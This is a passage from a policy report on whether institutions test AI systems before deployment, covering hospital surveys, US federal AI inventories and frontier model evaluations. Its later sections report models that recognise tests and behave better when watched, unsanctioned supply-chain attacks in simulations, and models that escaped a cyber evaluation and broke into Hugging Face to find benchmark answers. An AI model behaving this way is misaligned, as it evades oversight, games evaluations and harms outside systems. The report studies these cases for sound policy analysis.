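Yorke examined what the documents require, not what organisations do. Yorke used an AI system to help sort the passages and checked every entry against the source. Part of the contrast arises because Yorke compared a statute with a lot of non-binding guidance. An organisation that ignored disputed cases might still breach a broader duty, such as the AI Act's requirement of consistent performance.

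#### The case for discretion

The people who run a service usually know best which errors matter. A single accuracy threshold for all public services would treat American spelling in a witness statement as seriously as the wrong name for the attacker. A legal minimum of 90% accuracy would also have allowed the useless rule that always predicts "no burglary".

Yorke connects this argument to management-based regulation, in which the regulator requires organisations to develop controls but leaves the operational details to them. Yorke cites Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, who favour this approach because AI's uses and risks vary so much, provided that regulators have the capacity to keep examining what organisations do.

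#### The case against it

The organisation that wants to deploy a system often gets to design the test. It could raise the system's score by leaving out disputed cases, as happened in Yorke's experiment. None of the passages Yorke cites specifically addresses this. A manager under pressure to launch could leave out such cases without intending to deceive anyone.

Exercising discretion also takes expertise. The documents offer training and support, but Yorke notes that they do not show whether organisations have enough staff, time or skill for particular checks. A large ministry can hire a statistician to choose a threshold, while a small council may copy the example in the guidance.

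Vague rules also burden providers. The European Parliament and Council say that compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards arrived late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only delayed the problem. A law can be both too demanding and too loose, because a provider can spend a great deal on documentation and still not know how many errors are too many.

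#### Making organisations explain their choices

Yorke would keep the discretion but make organisations justify how they use it. They could publish a short record of the intended use, the version and configuration they tested, the cases they included and left out, the results, the rule for human review and who made the assessment. They would also have to list anything they had not tested. Yorke has not tested whether such a record works.

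Requiring disclosure still looks like a better remedy than a common pass mark. Any competent tester already has the facts to be disclosed, so the extra cost should be small. In the hiring example, one provider would have to disclose that it tested on 20 suitable applicants and the other that it tested on 200. An employer choosing between the two tools could then see that the 80% result from 200 applicants is much stronger evidence than the same result from 20.

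## Do institutions test before they deploy?

Rules that leave the details to organisations work only if the organisations test. Two groups in the United States have good public records of whether they test. Hospitals answer a yearly survey about their software, and federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI.

### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association first asked about predictive models, which estimate things such as a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment, in its 2023 technology survey. About 65% of the 2,425 responding hospitals used them, according to the University of Minnesota, whose researcher Paige Nong led the main analysis. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals using the models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

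The figures for 2024 look far better at first. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief, report that 82% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 74% for bias. But these percentages include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Nong's figures for 2023 appear to count only hospitals that tested all or most, because the brief has nearly the same numbers for that stricter measure:

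| Hospitals with predictive models that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |

The like-for-like rise was eight percentage points, not 21, because the 61% and 82% figures are not directly comparable. The share of hospitals that tested anything hardly changed, but the share that tested most of what they used grew.

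The two years in each row are comparable because the survey asked the same question both times, about the share of models that hospitals had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same surveys separately and got almost the same results.

However, the percentages may describe different groups of hospitals. The association changed the answer options for an earlier question that determines which hospitals count as users of predictive models, and the response rate fell from 58% to 51%. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that didn't respond were more often small, rural and independent. Both analyses weight the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

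In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether their models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% when asked about bias. The association asks the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology to fill in the survey. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the doctors who use them probably don't either.

The question also leaves out timing and sample size. A hospital could truthfully answer yes if it tested its sepsis model a year after launch, or on just 100 hospital stays. At the 7% rate in the Michigan study, only about seven of those patients would have had sepsis. The 71% therefore probably overestimates the share of hospitals that properly tested most of their models before using them.

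### Which hospitals test

Chang and colleagues also break the results down by type of hospital. These are the shares that tested all or most of their models:

| | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% |
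| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a system matters much more than its size. In 2024, large hospitals were nine points ahead of small ones on accuracy testing, while hospitals in systems were 35 points ahead of independent ones. Independent hospitals made no clear progress between the two years, so nearly all the national improvement came from hospitals in systems.

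Part of that lead may come from the question's wording, which lets a hospital count a test on data from elsewhere in its system. Such a test is better than none, but the first Epic sepsis model performed differently at hospitals with different patients. The for-profit figures also look odd, because the accuracy and bias percentages are identical in both years. This may be because a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

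Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong's team thinks this is because building a model and testing one take similar skills. Hospitals that buy finished models are therefore less likely to test them, even though they need to test more because they know less about how well the models suit their patients. Nearly four in five hospitals that used predictive models got at least some of them from their electronic records supplier.

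Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were also more likely to report local tests than hospitals that used models for billing. Nong told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2025) that the findings did not point to major clinical risks, because hospitals have lawyers and quality teams watching over clinical care. She worried more about scheduling and billing. A clinic that double-books patients who a model predicts will miss appointments may give them only five minutes with the doctor when they do come, and a hospital that uses a billing model could send people to debt collectors sooner. Among hospitals that used predictive models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024.

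Generative AI has since spread even faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% the year before. The most common use was software that writes a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. The paper gives no testing rates, and the 2024 testing figures date from before most hospitals had generative AI. Those figures also concern tests of measures such as sensitivity and specificity, which would not reveal whether a note left out an allergy.

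### Few devices have outcome trials

A hospital that can't run its own test will find few registered trials to rely on instead. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered trial. Only three of these trials had an outcome that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life, as the main measure. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for health, and the other three measured processes such as workflow.

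Of the 34 trials, nine had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine reported results for any subgroup. Industry sponsored 32 of them. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the incentives. Most AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device, which may itself have had little testing. Investors reward a company for clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device without evidence that patients benefit. The company then has little to gain from an expensive trial, and it risks a bad result if it runs one.

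Their search could have missed some trials, such as those that a hospital organised or that researchers registered abroad, because they found registrations mainly through links on the FDA's pages. But even if they missed nine out of ten outcome trials, only about 2% of devices would have one.

The other devices may still have been tested, because a manufacturer can measure accuracy without registering a trial. Not every device needs an outcome trial. If software outlines an organ on a scan and a radiologist corrects the outline, a good accuracy test may be enough. But accuracy is not enough for a device that changes who gets treated. In the English trial of chest X-ray software, for example, faster reports did not lead to clearly faster diagnoses. Hospitals that buy such devices usually have no comparable trial to consult.

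### The federal deadline of April 2026

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the White House's minimum practices, including tests before deployment, to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Journalists asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports the answers alongside the inventories that agencies had published:

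| Agency | What it did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them | How thorough the tests were |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use | The independent review and the monitoring plan |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot | An appeal process for its other two |
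| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact | Why it had changed its mind |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do of these five, and its uses included help in reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams. Its four withdrawals are the best sign that the deadline had some effect. The reasons for them are not public, but if it withdrew those systems because they lacked the required safeguards, the rule worked as intended.

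NASA told FedScoop that the right guardrails were in place, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The memorandum makes no exception for a review that is nearly done. NASA should have finished the review in time, obtained a waiver or paused the system.

Five departments had neither answered FedScoop nor published an update: Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, whose staff had written the federal brief on hospital testing. Agencies had had a year to prepare, and the previous administration had introduced similar practices in March 2024, though Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. In a December 2024 progress report, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) counted 29 deployed uses that affected safety or rights, 24 of which already met the practices then in force.

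### Changing the label instead of testing the system

An agency with an untested high-impact system can test it, stop using it, ask for a waiver or reclassify it as not high-impact. Reclassifying a system takes much less work than getting a waiver, which may explain why FedScoop found several reclassified systems but only one waiver that it could describe in detail.

The Department of Energy used that waiver to excuse a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had already labelled it as not high-impact, so the rule did not require a review anyway.

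Some of the new labels are easy to defend. The Energy Department's two systems were Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant, and Copilot Studio, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If staff use them to draft emails, the systems' output is not the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. Some agencies may have labelled their systems too cautiously at first. Penalizing them for correcting this would encourage agencies to start with the lowest label they could justify.

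The changes at Homeland Security are harder to assess. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the update that the department posted in July, more than three months late. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had decided that its mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted what it had written about the tool's safeguards. For a visa database with facial recognition, the department did give a reason that outsiders can dispute: officers use it as an advanced search, and its output is not a principal basis for any decision.

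An agency can also exempt a system from the requirements by relabelling it as a pilot. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did this with its licence-plate reader, which had been in operation since September 2025. It also removed the entries on the tool's safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE did not explain how a tool in use for most of a year could count as a limited pilot.

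Human review is another argument for a lower label. ICE's ELITE tool extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants, and officers check the leads before deciding what to do. The department presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it was not. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion article, calls the reliance on human review a fallacy. The memorandum partly supports that view, because human review alone does not exempt a system. The department could support its case by publishing how often officers reject ELITE's leads.

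The department also changed a label in the other direction, raising a tool used in airport screening to high-impact status and describing its safeguards. It listed an appeal process as not applicable, even though the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained, as Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out.

Waivers may now become more common. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a new directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. The department must still publish a summary of any waiver from the White House's minimum practices, so outsiders should at least be able to count those waivers.

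### Mobile Fortify

The best-documented case of a federal system that went live first is Mobile Fortify, a phone app for immigration officers. An officer photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to CBP, whose systems search government records for matches, and then displays possible identities.

ICE has used the app since 20 May 2025. In January 2026, when officers were already using its results to decide how to treat people, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* still listed the app's pre-deployment testing as "in-progress", along with its impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process. ICE wrote in the inventory that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment.

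ICE may not have missed a deadline at that point, since agencies had until April to document their compliance. It also explained its own lack of tests by stating that CBP owns the matching models and that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. CBP or its supplier, NEC, may have tested them well. But ICE is the deployer, and a test of the models would not necessarily cover photographs taken on a phone in poor light, or what an officer does when the app shows a wrong name. Democrats in Congress had asked ICE whether and how it tested the app before deployment, according to MeriTalk, but the inventory entry doesn't include that information.

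EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the department updated the entry on 12 June and quotes the new answer on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry does not include results from that monitoring or the rate at which the app misidentifies people.

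*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, October 2026) argues that the department failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. According to EconoTimes, the main complaint is that the inventory has too little detail for the public to judge the risks and effects of particular systems.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had been more favourable in February, when it found that the department's January inventory contained the required information. GAO had recommended in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 15 agencies, including Homeland Security, complete their inventories, so this was progress.

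The two judgements are compatible because GAO checked whether the information was there, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether it was useful. For example, Mobile Fortify's January entry had an answer in every risk management field, but the answers showed that the work was unfinished.

### What a completed record proves

An entry such as "testing complete" shows that someone in the agency made that claim. It doesn't show that the test used the agency's own cases, took place before launch, included enough cases or had a pass mark. On the British government's four-point scale for evidence, most of the public entries described here would score no higher than 1, as would a "yes" in the hospital survey.

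Homeland Security's entries also have a history of weak checks. GAO found in 2024 that the department did not verify whether the systems in its cybersecurity inventory were AI, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is 'not accurate'* (2024). Biometric Update reports that the department's inspector general later found it had no formal process for validating the data in its required AI reports. The inspector general also found 66 AI uses on the internal inventory that the department had left out of its public reporting without formal justification, according to EconoTimes.

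These records are more credible when they reflect badly on the institution that wrote them. ICE had no reason to invent unfinished tests, so its January entry is strong evidence that it deployed the app before completing the required work. Its later assurance about monitoring is weaker evidence because ICE benefits from giving it. For the same reason, hospitals that admit they don't test are more believable than hospitals that say they do.

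The inventories have also helped outsiders track changes, which the agencies may not have intended. The department published one version in January and another in July, so outsiders could see which labels had changed and which safeguards had disappeared. Outsiders also learned that a translation tool listed in January as not yet deployed had been used in immigration interviews since June 2025.

The inventories would be much more informative if agencies added the kind of short test record that Yorke proposes, along with the date of the test. For Mobile Fortify, the record could give the number of searches in the test and the share that returned the wrong person. Law enforcement agencies might object that such details would help people evade the system. That concern could justify withholding the matching threshold, but an overall error rate seems unlikely to help anyone evade the system.

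### The costs of testing

Some hospitals may skip testing because they find it too expensive, lack skilled staff, are not paid for the work, underestimate the possible harm, or think testing isn't required. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists these explanations from Nong's team. The survey did not ask hospitals for their reasons, so the explanations are plausible but unproven. Hospitals with high operating margins did test more, which fits the cost explanation.

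Nong told Tradeoffs that poorly funded hospitals must either use tools they can't validate or go without tools that might help their patients. She suggested something like the regional centres that once helped such hospitals adopt electronic records. Shared test laboratories would serve the same purpose. A rule that required local tests without funding for them would push these hospitals towards going without the tools.

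Earlier interviews by Nong show that there are obstacles besides money. She spoke to people at 13 academic medical centres, which generally have more resources than other hospitals. Some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others one person decided. Only four of the 13 said they considered fairness between groups of patients.

Federal agencies have lost some of the people who could do this work. GAO (2026) found that eight Homeland Security programmes each lost at least a fifth of their staff in the 2025 financial year, and that the department decided to dissolve its office for overseeing major purchases. These findings concern large programmes in general, not just AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found workforce problems in the Defense Department office that leads on responsible AI. A new strategy had put speed first nine months earlier.

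### The harm of delay

Delaying deployment can also hurt people. If a sepsis model saves lives, patients it could have saved may die while a hospital tests it. The value of testing depends on how likely the tool is to work, how long the test takes and how soon anyone would notice a failure without it.

To take invented numbers, suppose a hospital thinks a tool has an 80% chance of preventing one serious injury a month and a 20% chance of causing one. A three-month test delays the benefit, which means an expected 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, more injuries. Without the test, a bad tool would cause an expected 0.2 injuries a month until someone noticed. The two totals are equal after 12 months, so the test is worth running if a bad tool would otherwise go unnoticed for longer than that, assuming the test gives the right answer.

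A shorter test changes the result a great deal. If the hospital can finish in one month, the delay leads to only 0.8 injuries, and the test is worthwhile if a failure would go unnoticed for more than four months. The hospitals in Greater Manchester ran their X-ray software silently for just two months. A hospital that monitors a new tool closely enough to spot a failure within weeks has a better case for starting at once on a small scale.

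Failures can take more than a year to surface. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices, 6% of which were linked to recalls. Slightly more than half of the recalls came over a year after clearance. Recalls also tend to involve faults that someone has reported. If a risk score ranks a hospital's patients badly, the hospital's staff may never find out, because they don't know which patients the score should have flagged.

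The argument that testing causes harmful delay is strongest when a tool addresses a serious harm and the institution has no good alternative. It is much weaker for a billing model, where delay costs the hospital some money. ICE claims that Mobile Fortify saves time. Without the app, officers could still search several separate systems, though more slowly, whereas a false match from the app could put the wrong person in detention.

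ICE's case also shows why institutions may test too little even when they weigh benefits and drawbacks carefully. The agency benefits from faster identification, but most of the harm from an error falls on the person it misidentifies. A hospital has the same problem when its billing model sends the wrong patient to a debt collector. An institution that considers only the effects on itself will overestimate the harm of delay and underestimate the harm of mistakes.

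## Can an institution rely on tests of the underlying model?

An institution with few resources for testing may hope that others have already done the tests it needs. Suppose a benefits office wants an assistant that reads each application and tells the caseworker which documents are missing. The supplier builds the assistant on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. The model's developer tested it before release, and perhaps a government body did too. The office can use some of those results, but most of them aren't about what it needs to know.

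### What tests of frontier models ask

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure how much harm a model could help someone do, so a high score is bad. Testers might have the model attack a simulated computer network, or ask it questions whose answers would help someone make a biological weapon. They often switch off the safeguards first to find out the most the model can do. Tests of resistance to misuse leave the safeguards on and measure how easily people can get round them.

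Developers advertise general skill. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Some testers also study conduct, meaning whether a model does things nobody asked for.

| Test | Question | What the benefits office still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Could the model help someone attack a network or make a weapon? | Whether the assistant notices a missing payslip |
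| Resistance to misuse | Can users get round the safeguards? | Whether an applicant can hide instructions in an uploaded letter |
| General skill | How good is it at mathematics, coding or puzzles? | How often it misreads the office's own forms |
| Conduct | Does it take actions that nobody approved? | What it would do with access to the office's records |

A very capable model will probably read forms better than a weak one, so the skill results are relevant to the office, but they don't give an error rate for the applications it receives.

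### The US framework that nobody outside can read

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related work, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

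The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building would be covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early, and can help the government choose those partners. The order doesn't allow any of this to be used to create a mandatory licence. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nonetheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

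On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public doesn't know which models it includes, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it in mid-October.

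The benefits office therefore can't find out from the government whether its model went through the process. Knowing would not help much anyway, because the assessments measure offensive hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A result below the threshold shows only that a model is not exceptionally good at hacking, and the same model could still be very bad at reading payslips.

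Some models may be exempt from White House vetting. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports a planned exemption for models that anyone can download. An office that wants to keep applicants' data on its own servers might well choose one of these.

The hacking benchmark is secret because publishing it could help attackers and would let developers train on it. But the order classifies only the benchmark and threshold, not the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the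 final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make the hacking assessments more credible, but the assessments would still not cover anything a benefits office does.

### The US testing centre

NIST also houses a small centre that tests frontier models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

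Outsiders could once read some of the results. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that Congress began asking in August about the lack of public reports. By then the centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next had resigned after a few months.

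Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

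The critics are describing what could happen, and the sources for the new reporting lines are mostly anonymous. But the centre's published remit already mixes roles. It is the industry's main point of contact in government, and it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A bank would hesitate to have its model validators also promote the models. The end of publication affects the benefits office more immediately, because the office can't use unpublished findings, however independent they are.

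### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a written answer to Parliament in October 2025 that it had tested more than 30. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

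The AI Security Institute also publishes unflattering results about named models. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. On its launch page, OpenAI had called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". Both statements could be true, since alignment covers many kinds of behaviour, but a buyer would want to read both.

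Developers take part voluntarily. Narayan told Parliament in July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given the institute early access to their recent main models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the government declined to back a bill to ban developing superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures.

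The argument for a statutory duty is that a developer can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when it expects a bad result. The arguments against it are that the largest developers already cooperate and that Parliament would have to define what the law covers. eWeek points out that Parliament would need to choose between testing the base model and testing an agent, which is a model with tools, passwords and network access. A duty to test the base model would be simpler to write but would miss much of the risk.

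Parliament has had some difficulty supervising the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting, almost two months after its first request. But even a well-supervised institute with legal powers would probably keep testing for national security risks, so a British council that wants to know whether a model can answer questions about housing benefit correctly would have to test that itself.

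### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and goal of each game, and people can solve all the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run verified by ARC Prize, which runs the test. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the previous version, which scored 99.9% and 62.7% on the two setups. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so they fit. The standard setup compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

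Both scores are legitimate, and OpenAI's launch page leads with the higher one. Whether the benefits office should expect a similar score depends on how the supplier built the assistant. If the software sends each document to the model as a fresh request and discards the reasoning, the assistant is closer to the standard setup.

Another setting, reasoning effort, controls how much the model thinks before it answers. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. The low-effort run also cost more, about $38,000 compared with about $26,000 at maximum effort, so an office that turned the effort down to save money would have spent more on this test. With the adapted setup, effort hardly affected the score, which was always above 96%. So an office can't predict what one setting will do without knowing the others. Yorke found the same kind of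 dependence in ordinary office work, in an experiment with parliamentary questions.

The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and benefit claims often have neither.

### Which version did the testers use?

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that 14% of the answers the chatbots gave in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

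Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results from the ordinary website. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an earlier test after which two companies gave the same explanation. Anthropic said then that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to add them to the developer interface later.

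Anthropic's objection is fair if the question is what voters see. It is much less reassuring to an election office that wants to build its own chatbot for voters, because the office would use the developer interface and, if Anthropic is right, would not get all the safeguards. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards don't help much anyway. In either case, the office has to test its own chatbot, and it should ask the supplier which protections come with the developer interface and which it has to add.

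Another test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found similar problems with general questions in English. It found that 29% of answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, though only 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. The two tests used different questions and definitions of error, so the similarity between the 12% and the 14% may be a coincidence.

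Government tests have the opposite problem, because the testers often remove safeguards on purpose. In July, the AI Security Institute ran 122 cyber tests in which models had internet access and the developers' filters for cyber misuse were switched off. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, and some reached real people and systems. Such tests are a good way to find out what a model might do at worst, but eWeek rightly cautions against applying the figures directly to normal customers.

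### Models that recognise a test

A tester wants to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. If the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then, the results will be too favourable.

Models can often tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Today's models are much more capable, so they may well do better.

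Recognizing a test can also change what a model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

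OpenAI disclosed an extreme case of the second problem in July 2026. During a cyber evaluation, its models escaped onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the benchmark's solutions. A model that searches for the answers is treating the task as a test, and its score may have little to do with the skill the test is meant to measure.

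A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises none of the test cases, the chance of 300 clean results is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of them, it misbehaves in only 0.2% of test cases, and the chance rises to 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. After a clean result, a tester using the rule of three would conclude that the rate of harmful behaviour is at most 1%, half the true rate.

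A model's ability to detect testing matters most for tests of conduct and misuse. The benefits assistant presumably doesn't misread payslips on purpose, so its error rate on them should be about the same whether or not it detects a test. For tests of conduct, the office has an advantage over the developer because it can use real applications. In a silent trial, the model receives exactly what it would receive in use, so it has little to help it tell the two apart, provided that its instructions don't mention a test.

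### Harm before release

Tests before public release can also come too late. Many developers' safety policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, focus on such tests, and in January 2025 an organisation that itself evaluates frontier models criticised this focus. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares the tests to crash tests for cars, which make sense because a car mostly endangers people once it is on the road. A powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company:

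- Someone could steal the model's weights and use them without any safeguards.
- Employees could misuse the model in secret.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

METR wants developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before using them widely inside the company, if not earlier. It also wants them to forecast what their next models will be able to do, protect the weights, monitor internal use and disclose their policies, though it accepts that some details have to stay secret for security. It still considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent outsiders from misusing a model.

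The Hugging Face break-in supports METR's argument, because the harm came from an evaluation rather than a customer. The executive order does little about this problem, because its 30 days of government access come before release to trusted partners, and Section 3 doesn't limit how long the developer's staff can use the model before then.

A benefits office can't do much about what happens inside OpenAI, but it can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If caseworkers try the assistant on real applications before the go/no-go decision, applicants' bank statements may end up on the supplier's servers before anyone tests the security. The office should settle data protection and access rights before the first trial with real files.

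Trusted partners need to be particularly careful. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that could get access to covered models for cyber defence. These institutions usually have few testers, and they may use a model before most outside evaluators have seen it.

### What the benefits office can reuse

The office can reuse a model-level result if it knows which version and setup the testers used and the result would be much the same in any office. Whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon hardly depends on who bought it, and the office has neither the expertise nor any reason to repeat that test. But how often the model overlooks a missing tenancy agreement depends heavily on the office's forms, scans and instructions.

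| Result from elsewhere | How the office can use it | What it must establish itself |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Accept it, if a credible tester has published it | That the assistant can reach only the systems and data it needs |
| Resistance to misuse | Treat it as a starting point | Whether the finished assistant withstands attacks, including ones hidden in documents |
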